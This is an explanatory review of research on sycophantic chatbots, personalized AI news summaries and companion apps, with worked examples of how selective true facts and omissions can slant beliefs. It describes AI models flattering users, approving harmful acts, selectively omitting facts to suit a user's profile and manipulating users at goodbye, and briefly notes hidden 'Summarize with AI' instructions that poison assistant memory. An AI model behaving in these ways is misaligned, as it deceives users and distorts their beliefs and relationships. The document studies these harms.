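Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models approved of what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models approved 49% more often than humans did. This appears to be a gap in percentage points, because the human rate was zero for one set of cases, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those posts. They also approved of the acts described in 47% of statements about harmful behavior,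 such as forging a signature.

The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone left rubbish hanging on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply said that visitors to such parks should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, people who got approval rated themselves about one point more in the right, and half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in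 someone else's conflict and read a single reply.

In their messages to the other person, 50% of participants who had received approval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. If Ines's chatbot never mentions how her sister might have seen the quarrel, Ines may not consider it.

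A friendlier tone did not change these effects, and neither did telling people that the reply came from an AI or a human. People trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13% more willing to use it again, which gives its owner a commercial reason to keep it approving.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from approval and how much from disapproval. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. They measured intentions right after one conversation, so a longer trial is needed to find out what happens to relationships over several weeks. They also did not vary what the chatbot knew about the user, so the experiments show the effects of agreement regardless of its cause.

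Agreement can change political opinions too. Rathje, Ye and colleagues ran three experiments with 3,285 people for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty before and after a short conversation. One group talked to a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, another to one instructed to question it, and a third to GPT-4o without special instructions. A fourth group talked to GPT-4o about cats and dogs.

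The next experiment covered abortion, immigration and healthcare, and used GPT-5. Across the experiments, affirming chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, and questioning chatbots did the reverse. People preferred the affirming chatbot and considered it unbiased, but considered the questioning one highly biased. The chatbot that made people more extreme would therefore score better in surveys about satisfaction or bias.

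In the last experiment, the researchers tested facts and validation separately, using some chatbots that gave facts on one side of the issue and others that only expressed approval or disapproval. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain participants' views were, and validation accounted for their enjoyment. A developer who removed the validation but kept the one-sided facts might make the chatbot less pleasant but leave it almost as persuasive.

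### How true statements can produce a false belief

A chatbot that states only true facts can still mislead a user who reasons perfectly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, showed this with a mathematical model and simulated conversations. Their example is a user who doesn't know whether vaccines are safe. In the model they are, and she starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

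1. The user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time and says the opposite 30% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two news headlines. Because vaccines are safe, each headline has a 60% chance of being reassuring and a 40% chance of being alarming.
3. The chatbot reports one headline. An impartial chatbot picks at random, and a sycophantic one picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated.
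4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. She assumes that the chatbot picked at random.

Chandra and colleagues varied how often the chatbot was sycophantic, from never to always, and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened in half of the conversations when the chatbot could invent headlines and always said what pleased the user. She learned nothing about the world from such a chatbot, so she drifted towards whatever she had happened to say early on.

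Forbidding invented headlines lowered the risk but did not remove it. The paper's settings make it possible to work out why. Take a chatbot that is always sycophantic but always truthful. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, it can report an alarming headline unless both are reassuring, so she gets one with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64%. When she says they are safe, she gets an alarming headline only if both are alarming, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. If p is her current belief that vaccines are dangerous, then:

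chance of an alarming headline = 0.64p + 0.16(1 − p)

When p is above about 71%, the next headline is more likely than not to strengthen her false belief, which makes her more likely to state it again. Each alarming headline multiplies the odds she gives to danger by 1.5, and each reassuring one divides them by 1.5. If she starts at 50%, a surplus of three alarming headlines brings her to 77%, and a surplus of twelve brings her past 99%. Most users learn the truth because reassuring headlines are more common, but an unlucky run of alarming ones at the start can be enough to convince someone of the danger.

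Her only mistake is assuming that the headlines are a random sample. Chandra and colleagues therefore also simulated a user who suspects sycophancy and tries to estimate from the replies how common it is. She was much harder to mislead, but she could still be misled. If the chatbot keeps confirming her opinion, it may be flattering her, or she may be right. A sycophantic chatbot that reported only true headlines misled her more often than one that invented them. The researchers suggest that sycophancy is harder for her to detect when the chatbot selects facts.

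However, such cases must be rare. If a user starts at 50% and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, a standard result in probability implies that she becomes 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over all the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. The researchers reply that small rates matter when a chatbot has many users, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

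The simulated user also hears nothing about vaccines from anyone else. A real user has a doctor, friends and other news, though she may also reason less carefully. The model shows that selective agreement can be enough to make someone confident in a false belief, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens to real people.

Chandra and colleagues did not give their chatbot a memory, but their settings suggest what effect one could have. In their model, an unsure user sometimes voices the view opposite to the false belief, and she then tends to get a headline that supports it, which slows her drift towards the false belief. If the chatbot instead followed a stored profile listing her as worried about vaccines, it would report an alarming headline 64% of the time, whatever she said that day. A user who didn't know about this selection would tend to drift towards the false belief even if she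 started with only mild doubts about vaccines.

Reporting both headlines every time would solve the problem in the model, because the chatbot would have nothing to select. But an assistant answering a real question has hundreds of relevant facts to choose from and has to leave most of them out.

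## Checking a personalized news summary for slant and omission

*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's yearly Digital News Report, reports that 10% of people surveyed worldwide get news from AI chatbots each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% call AI their main source. Use is higher among people who describe themselves as very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), whose profiles would give an assistant the strongest views to agree with.

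Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a source is reliable. Across 27 markets, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. Only 9% of respondents use chatbots for news, so the 4% is nearly half of those users, if their own accounts are accurate. The other users don't regularly see the articles behind the answer.

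### Services that assemble a briefing

Some services now prepare a briefing before the user asks a question. Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025) reported in September that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT Pulse, which sent some paying customers five to ten cards a day based on their earlier conversations. OpenAI has since decided to retire it. OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT Pulse*, directs users to scheduled tasks, which can produce a daily briefing from their interests and past chats. Google's Gemini also has scheduled tasks, and Komando's *How to make Gemini brief you every morning for free* (2026) reported in November that they had become free in the US.

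Gemini also has a feature called Daily Brief, which has been free in the US since September (Li, 2026, *Gemini app makes Daily Brief free in the US*). It contains little news, since Google says its main items come from the user's email, calendar and chats. Dreambeans, a separate Google app, covers more. It offers daily collections of stories on personalized topics, drawing on sources such as the user's searches and YouTube activity (Google, 2026, *Dreambeans*). 9to5Google reports that users can tell the app what they want more stories about and what it should never show.

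The Washington Post's "Your Personal Podcast" chooses topics from the listener's reading history, according to OPB's *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI* (2025). Semafor's *‘Iterate through’* revealed that the Post launched it even though between 68% and 84% of the scripts had failed in each round of internal tests. Testers were told to fail a script whenever they were in doubt, so the rate of serious faults was probably lower.

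In *Using AI to create a personalised daily briefing*, the blogger dantaylorwatt describes asking ChatGPT for a daily round-up of AI and media news. One morning it sent three stories, and he was pleased because he had asked for no padding. But a reader can't tell from three stories which others the assistant considered.

### Four places where a summary can lean

Suppose Ines asks her assistant for the week's local news. It could favour her side in four places.

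| Where it leans | What happens in Ines's briefing | How she might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | It covers the rent cap but not a builder's decision to cancel a block of flats | She sees another outlet's front page |
| Facts | It reports the cap but not that rents can rise freely between tenants | She reads the full article |
| Framing | It calls the cap "relief" and the objections "complaints" | She pays attention to the wording |
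| Sources | It relies on a tenants' newsletter and one sympathetic paper | She looks at the links |

Missing facts are the hardest problem for the reader to notice. She can look up a claim that seems false, and she can see a loaded word or a one-sided list of links in the summary. To notice a missing fact, she would have to know it already or read the original, and she has little reason to check a summary that suits her.

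Software has trouble with omissions too. In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tried to detect whether a summary had used a particular fact. They replaced that fact in the source with a similar one, such as a different date, without changing the summary. If the summary had used the original fact, a language model should then assign it a lower probability. On 80 matched pairs from a collection of meeting summaries, the method ranked a summary that covered the fact above one that omitted it about 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing and 64% for the best method that only compared the texts. The method is useful as a first filter but too unreliable to replace a human reader.

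### What browser summaries do without a profile

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They took political articles from 15 US outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. A script opened each article in each browser and requested the default summary. This produced 41,331 summaries of 13,777 articles in February and March 2026.

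A language model then compared every sentence with the article. In an average summary, the article fully supported 82.8% of sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The remaining 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out, often background information that tended to be correct. Edge did best, with 88.3% of sentences supported, and Chrome did worst, with 76.6%. The outlet's politics made no significant difference to accuracy.

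Another model rated the slant of each article and summary. When it rated an article as partisan, the summary was often milder.

| Type of article | Share of summaries that were more neutral than the article |
|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 28.3% |
| Right-leaning | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Democrats | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 22.6% |

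The summaries rarely added slant, and 94.7% of the summaries of neutral articles were also neutral. But most summaries of slanted articles were no less slanted than the originals. The browsers also toned down praise of Republicans much more often than criticism of them. Xia and colleagues suggest this may reflect how the articles express their views rather than a bias in the tools. An older study, *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024), found a lean in the same direction in summaries of 20,344 articles on subjects such as abortion and immigration. Several models' summaries favoured the Democrats, most of all on gun control and healthcare.

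The browser results are reassuring for readers whose browser has no information about them. The researchers supplied no user profile and started a new conversation for every article, so they could not test what happens when an assistant has information about which side its reader favors.

None of the audit's 11 measures counted missing facts. Leaving out an accusation can make a partisan article look neutral, and a summary of an angry article about evictions might seem calmer because it never mentions them. The browsers also consistently refused to summarize pages from Breitbart and ZeroHedge, so Xia and colleagues had to drop both outlets from the audit.

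### What happens when the model has a viewpoint to match

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, gave ChatGPT two personas without naming a party. One opposed abortion and diversity programmes, put gun rights first and worried about vaccination, while the other held the opposite views. They stored these opinions either in ChatGPT's memory or in its custom instructions, a text box for standing requests, and then asked eight questions on other subjects.

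The answers often followed the persona's politics. When the personas with custom instructions asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT suggested finishing border barriers to the Republican and clean energy to the Democrat. It told both personas that voter registration should be necessary, but discussed problems with the current system only in its answers to the Democratic persona. This is close to the kind of omission Ines should worry about, although the question was a general one and not about a news article, and the researchers compared single answers, which vary by chance.

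Only one question was a request for news. The personas and a control account with no stored opinions received a total of 30 stories from March 2025, and the choice of stories was unrelated to politics. The framing may have differed in six headlines about the end of the Gaza ceasefire. Both headlines given to the Democratic persona named Israel as the side that broke it, and neither of the Republican persona's did. The control account got one of each, so the pattern could easily be chance.

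Models can slant a summary when asked. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models summarize 1,000 articles in a faithful, centrist, left-wing or right-wing way. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled each summary without being shown the request. When Grok 4 was asked for a left-wing summary, Gemini labelled the result left-wing 95% of the time, and when it was asked for a right-wing one, Gemini labelled it right-wing 83% of the time. The figures were 85% and 61% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12% and 7% for the small model Qwen 3. Gemini labelled most of the failures centrist. These percentages depend on a single AI judge, and in a separate test none of the nine models, including Gemini, matched the reference labels for more than 48% of articles. Still, the judge alone is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Grok and Qwen.

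Kennedy and colleagues explicitly asked for each slant. An assistant with a profile would have to infer the slant and then decide to apply it, and the browser audit suggests that models drift towards neutral wording unless asked for something else. Testing is needed to find out whether a model given a profile would apply the slant or stay neutral.

A user can also introduce slant through the wording of her question. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite a 2024 experiment in which conversational AI search led to selective exposure and more polarized opinions, even with a model designed to be neutral. If Ines asks "How will the cap help tenants?", an assistant can answer accurately without mentioning the builders. A test of the profile's effect therefore has to use the same question each time.

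### Whether memory changes the news

In April 2026, CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See*, an article from Columbia University's Tow Center, stated that no study had directly tested how personalization features influence the presentation of news and news sources. The closest evidence came from Jain and colleagues, who found that a model's policy explanations matched students' politics more closely when the model had predicted those politics accurately.

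CJR gives two reasons to worry about the gap. The first is that users often don't choose what an assistant remembers. In a study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories from 80 people, the system had created 96% without being asked. The second is that outsiders can tamper with memory. Microsoft's security researchers found that 31 companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons, telling assistants to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend its products first. A reader who pressed such a button on one article might get different sources for the next.

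*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, autumn 2026) tested whether a single remembered sentence changes which sources a model cites. Six recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, each with the same ten search results. Nine of the results were split evenly between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth promoted a false claim or a conspiracy theory. Hagar ran each combination of model, question and memory ten times, for 3,000 answers in total.

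| What the model remembered about the user | Change compared with no memory |
|---|---|
| Likes to read a named publisher | 33 to 39 more answers per 100 had that publisher among the first three citations |
| Identifies as a Republican | A right-leaning source replaced a left-leaning one in about one answer in five |
| Identifies as a Democrat | A slight shift to the left, not statistically significant |
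| Distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election | A shift to the right like the Republican one, and 6 more answers per 100 cited the false or conspiratorial article |
| Keeps a houseplant on their desk | No detectable change |

The houseplant memory shows that adding just any sentence isn't enough to change the answers. The user's occupation also made no significant difference, although Hagar had chosen two with strong political leanings, college professor and real estate broker. In this test, the models responded to stated politics and preferences but not to a weak hint like occupation. The Democratic memory may have had little effect because the answers already leaned left without any memory.

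The result for misinformation varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the doubtful article in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. An answer may link to a false claim to correct it, so a citation is not necessarily an endorsement. The memory combines distrust of the media with a theory about the election, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

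Hagar used research software, not a commercial assistant, and real memories are longer and messier than one sentence. The experiment also measured only sources. There still seems to be no published test of whether memory changes the facts in a news summary.

### A key-fact check with two opposite profiles

A newsroom, a regulator or a patient user could run such a test on one article at a time:

1. Choose an article about a disputed subject. Using a fixed article keeps the choice of stories and sources out of the result.
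2. Recruit raters from both sides and have them agree on ten key facts in the article. Either side may propose a fact, and the other may reject it for being wrong or trivial, but not for being inconvenient.
3. Ask the raters which facts each side would dislike, and aim for equal numbers.
4. Write two profiles with opposite opinions and identical circumstances.
5. Request a summary of the same length for each profile and one with no profile, in the same words, and repeat this several times.
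6. Have people who don't know which profile produced which summary count the facts each one omits.

Raters in step 2 may need a reminder of what summaries tend to omit. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) used a language model to sort the omissions in 1,000 English and Chinese news articles into eight types. The types include missing background, missing information about who is responsible, and missing reactions from people the story affects.

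In this invented example, Ines and a landlord ask their assistants to summarize the same article about the rent cap. The assistants have information about which side each user is on. The raters have agreed on these ten facts.

| Key fact | Who would dislike it | Ines's summary | Landlord's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council passed the cap by seven votes to six | Neither | Included | Included |
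| Rents can rise by at most 3% a year | Neither | Included | Included |
| The cap starts in January | Neither | Included | Included |
| The council will review it after three years | Neither | Included | Included |
| The city's economist expects 400 fewer new flats over five years | Ines | **Omitted** | Included |
| A third of the savings will go to households with above-average incomes | Ines | **Omitted** | Included |
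| Owners can set a new rent when a tenant moves out | Ines | **Omitted** | Included |
| Rents have risen twice as fast as wages since 2021 | Landlord | Included | **Omitted** |
| Evictions for unpaid rent have doubled since 2021 | Landlord | Included | **Omitted** |
| Owners who overcharge will face fines | Landlord | Included | **Omitted** |

Ines reads: "The council voted seven to six to limit rent increases to 3% a year from January. Since 2021, rents have risen twice as fast as wages and evictions for unpaid rent have doubled. Owners who overcharge will face fines. The council will review the cap after three years."

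The landlord reads, "The council voted seven to six to limit rent increases to 3% a year from January. The city's economist expects 400 fewer new flats over five years, and a third of the savings will go to households with above-average incomes. Owners can set a new rent when a tenant moves out. The council will review the cap after three years."

Every sentence in both summaries is true, and an accuracy check like the one in the browser audit would give each 100%. Neither uses loaded language. They even omit the same number of facts, so the total alone would not reveal a problem. A simple score does:

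lean = share of disliked facts omitted − share of the other side's disliked facts omitted

Ines's score is 3/3 − 0/3 = 1, the highest possible, and the landlord's is the same. A summary that dropped one fact from each side would score zero. Both readers also need some of the missing facts. Ines could face a much higher rent if she moved, and the landlord could break the law without knowing the penalty.

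Chance alone could produce such a pair. Suppose an assistant always keeps the four neutral facts and drops three of the other six at random. There are 20 ways to choose three facts from six, so it would drop exactly the three its reader dislikes one time in 20. Anyone who tested enough articles would find a striking example. Testing 20 articles with ten summaries per profile would give much better evidence, and the tester should report the average, not the worst case.

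If summaries generated without the landlord's profile also leave out evictions, wages and fines, the omissions come from the model or the article rather than the profile.

Testing a commercial assistant requires care with its memory. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu repeated their personas' opinions up to ten times without ChatGPT saving any of them. Longer discussions worked for some opinions, but others had to be introduced with "Remember that". Two profiles built this way could differ in length and detail as well as in opinion. A cleaner method would be to dictate both in matching sentences and read the saved memories before the test.

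The check counts the economist's warning as included even if it comes in the last half-sentence, so raters should also note where each disliked fact appears and how the summary words it. The check should be paired with a test for sources, which could follow Hagar's design, and a test that compares the story lists in two people's briefings.

The list of facts can be incomplete, because opposing sides sometimes ignore the same thing. *NewsLens* (2026) describes a system that compares progressive and conservative accounts of a story to find what both leave out. In its Kashmir material, neither account covered independent verification of the casualty figures. The system's evaluation had only 15 cases, but raters from two camps could easily miss the same fact. For the rent cap, a third rater with no stake in the dispute could read the council's documents and add any important fact that both sides,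 or the article, had missed.

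## What companion apps and always-agreeable chatbots do over time

To learn what personalized media does to people over a year, researchers need people who have used it for that long. Companion apps, whose chatbot characters people use mainly for company, role-play or emotional support, have many such users. Replika opened to the public in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and no other kind of product has supplied so many people with personalized fiction and conversation for so long. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts Replika at 2.5 million users, Character.AI at 28 million active users and the Chinese service XiaoIce at more than 660 million.

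On Character.AI, people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, romantic partners, mentors and therapists, some of them created by users. A chat there is often both a story and a conversation, so in a single reply the chatbot can suit a user's taste in fiction and tell her that she was right about her sister.

### How a user shapes a character

Suppose Ines uses a companion app to create Marta, a sharp-tongued lighthouse keeper. She writes a few lines about Marta's past and manner, and the model generates each reply from that description and the conversation so far. If Ines dislikes a reply, companion apps commonly let her ask for another version, choose among several, or edit the text herself.

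One evening Marta says Ines was unfair to her sister. Ines keeps asking for new versions of the reply until Marta takes her side. The model bases its next reply on the conversation Ines kept, in which Marta has always taken her side, so that reply is likely to be friendly too. After a few weeks, Marta no longer speaks sharply to Ines, though her description still includes a sharp tongue.

A little arithmetic shows how strong this selection can be. If Marta criticizes Ines in 40% of first versions, and Ines asks for a new version each time, up to twice, the share of criticism in the conversation she keeps is:

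0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

The real drop would be smaller, because versions of one reply tend to resemble each other. But the process requires neither a stored profile nor a model that tends to flatter. It is closer to selective exposure than to a filter bubble, because Ines herself selects the replies.

Users also bring their expectations to new chatbots. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 users of AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week.

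### A year with Character.AI

For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,182 US users of Character.AI, half of whom had been on the platform for more than a year. About twelve months later, they surveyed 439 of these users again. They scored how large a part the chatbots played in each person's daily life, how much the person used them for companionship, and how freely the person told them private things. To measure well-being, they asked people to rate six statements, such as "I am satisfied with my life", from 1 to 7.

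Heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Someone who started one standard deviation above the average for intensity of use was, other things being equal, about 0.43 standard deviations above it a year later. Heavy early users also later sought more companionship from the chatbots and told them more. But 108 of the 439 users had stopped altogether. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their relationship with the chatbots at least partly as companionship rose from 173 to 217.

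People who used the chatbots more at the second survey reported slightly lower well-being, even after the researchers adjusted for well-being a year earlier. To see whether time with other people could explain this, Zhang and colleagues multiplied two links. One standard deviation more intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people in person, and one standard deviation more of that time went with about 0.14 higher well-being:

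−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The indirect effect of early use, through continued use, is similar in size, at −0.02 to −0.03. That is a few hundredths of a point on the seven-point scale, too small for anyone to notice in themselves.

Zhang and colleagues' estimates suggest that less time with people accounts for roughly a quarter of the link between chatbot use and lower well-being, although they conclude that it is the main explanation. After they accounted for time with people, an association of −0.05 to −0.06 remained. It wasn't statistically significant, so its size is uncertain, but that doesn't show it is zero.

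The panel also doesn't prove that chatbots cause any of this. The researchers asked about time with people only in the second survey, when they also asked about current chatbot use and well-being. A user who moved to a new city between the surveys would probably see fewer people, use the chatbot more and feel worse, and the data would look the same as if the chatbot use had come first.

Almost 63% of the original group didn't return, mostly because they had left the website where they were recruited. Heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to come back. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but they could adjust only for what they had measured. The true link is weaker than the estimate if the missing heavy users were thriving, and stronger if they were doing badly.

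### Three weeks with an agreeable adviser

Randomly assigning people to different chatbots can rule out explanations like the move to a new city. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues did this in a series of five studies with 3,075 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (2026). They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, different instructions. The sycophantic version supported the user's views, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning.

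People told the researchers that they wanted understanding and validation from friends and family far more than from AI, but the sycophantic version gave them both. Compared with people who had talked to the neutral version, those who had one conversation with the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

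In the longest study, 1,364 people either had twelve conversations with one of the three versions over three weeks or had none. The sycophantic group's preference for advice from friends and family over advice from the AI was 0.37 points weaker than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale (d = 0.19). People in the sycophantic group were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions, averaging 5.51 points against 5.70 in the neutral group (d = 0.20).

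The statistic d measures the difference between two groups in standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.20 means that a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the chatbots made no difference. The effect is small, but it appeared after only three weeks.

The drop in satisfaction seems to come from comparing the chatbot with people. People in the neutral group felt better understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction.

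The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ significantly on several other measures: how much time they spent with others, how well understood they felt by them, how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong, and how they rated themselves compared with the average person. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more than a neutral conversation did. Cheng and colleagues found stronger effects from a single conversation, but they compared approval with disapproval.

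Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. These topics probably made the chatbot versions differ more than they would in everyday use. However, the chatbot kept no memory between conversations, and a companion that remembers a user might make her feel better understood. The results on advice and satisfaction come from weekly surveys, but the people without AI filled in only the first and last surveys, so these results compare an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one, not with having no chatbot.

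In the last study, 500 people tried all three versions, unlabeled and in random order, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than others to say their choice understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Each trial lasted only three exchanges, and the study doesn't settle whether a preference like this should decide how an assistant behaves.

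### Trials that found no harm, or some benefit

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups didn't differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (a score covering friendships, belonging and support) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

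People who saw Replika as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more, usually for the better. But those who most wanted company at the start also tended to see it as more humanlike, and their social health scores showed no matching change. In a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of respondents from the Replika group had kept chatting with it, while 62% of the other group had kept playing word games.

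Guingrich and Graziano's trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, which gave it an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. It would probably have missed the effects that Ibrahim and colleagues found, which were less than half that size.

In a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers varied whether people typed or spoke and whether they discussed personal matters, other matters or anything they liked. Neither difference significantly affected loneliness, time with others, emotional dependence on AI or problematic use. People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, but they chose how much to use it, so unhappiness may have led to the heavier use.

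*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that preferences did change in this trial. Among people who had personal conversations with ChatGPT for five minutes a day, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3% and the preference for an AI rose by 11.6%. Preferences changed little among those who discussed other matters. The model had no instructions to act as a companion, so the shift that Ibrahim and colleagues found may not require deliberate flattery. Both results concern whom people say they would turn to, and they may still call a friend when they have a problem.

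Other experiments have found that companions help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) reports that talking to one relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. De Freitas, one of its authors, writes in his review that it worked better than watching YouTube or keeping a journal. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but didn't build up.

Relief may also last longer for some people. *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of severely lonely students in China. After one, three and five months, loneliness had fallen further among students who used Replika than among those who relied on standard psychological support.

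### Which comes first, loneliness or the chatbot

Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, tried to work out without an experiment whether using chatbots socially causes loneliness, loneliness causes people to use chatbots socially, or both. They surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia up to four times over a year. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that 2,149 people took part and 979 completed every survey. In each round, between 26% and 30% had used a chatbot socially, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions.

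Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months after that. This suggests a loop in which loneliness leads to chatting and chatting adds to loneliness, but the evidence that chatting adds to loneliness comes from a single question about isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use didn't predict feeling less connected.

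The researchers call the analysis exploratory and advise caution. The order of events also doesn't rule out a separate cause, such as a slowly fading friendship, that affects chatting first and isolation later. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that the broader measure reflects a more stable trait that a few months of chatting would hardly change. That would explain the difference, although chance would also explain it.

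### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things over different periods.

| Study | Length | Comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* | One chat to one week | Other activities, and talking to a person | Less loneliness after a chat |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 3 weeks | Word games | No average difference |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | A neutral chatbot | Slightly less satisfaction with social life |
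| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other ways of using the same chatbot | No difference between the assigned groups |
| Hedrih, on students in China | 5 months | Standard psychological support | Less loneliness |
| Folk and Dunn | 1 year | People's own earlier answers | More isolation after more use, on one of two measures |
| Zhang and colleagues | About 1 year | Lighter users | Slightly lower well-being |

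A chat can make someone feel better that day without making her less lonely months later, so the first and last rows don't contradict each other. But duration can't fully explain the difference, because the Chinese students still benefited after five months. They were severely lonely to begin with, and the comparison group had ordinary support, which may have been easy to improve on.

Chatbots do less well when they are compared with a better alternative. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which university students kept a journal or interacted with either a supportive chatbot or a randomly chosen fellow student. Loneliness fell most among those paired with a fellow student, and the chatbot reduced it no more than the journal did. De Freitas objects that the paired students had met briefly in person, and that the chatbot may have kept no memory between sessions.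 Even so, a lonely person would want to know how a chatbot compares with the people she could realistically see.

The trials are also poor tests of whether chatting displaces time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues compared groups who talked to a chatbot for similar amounts of time, so any loss of time with friends would have affected both groups. In the Replika trial, the word games took the same ten minutes as the chats. The panel includes people who chat for hours a day, but they chose to do so. To test displacement, a trial would need to change how long people spend with a companion and record how much time they spend with other people.

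Evidence is mixed on whether companions and agreeable chatbots affect some types of user more than others. *The Rise of AI Companions*, an earlier study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), looked at companion users at a single point in time. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being. In a survey of 404 regular users, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that the amount of use didn't directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, social network size and problematic use were relevant. But the effects in the three-week sycophancy trial were no stronger among people with weaker social ties, and the vulnerable people in the Replika trial, of whom there were only 31, reported no larger effects than the rest.

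Together, the studies suggest that using a chatbot for ten minutes a day for a few weeks is unlikely to do large harm to the average adult. The effects on people who spend hours a day with a companion for years are much less certain.

### When the user says goodbye

How long people stay depends partly on what the software does when they try to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that many users say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, especially after long conversations, which gives the app a clear sign that they are about to go.

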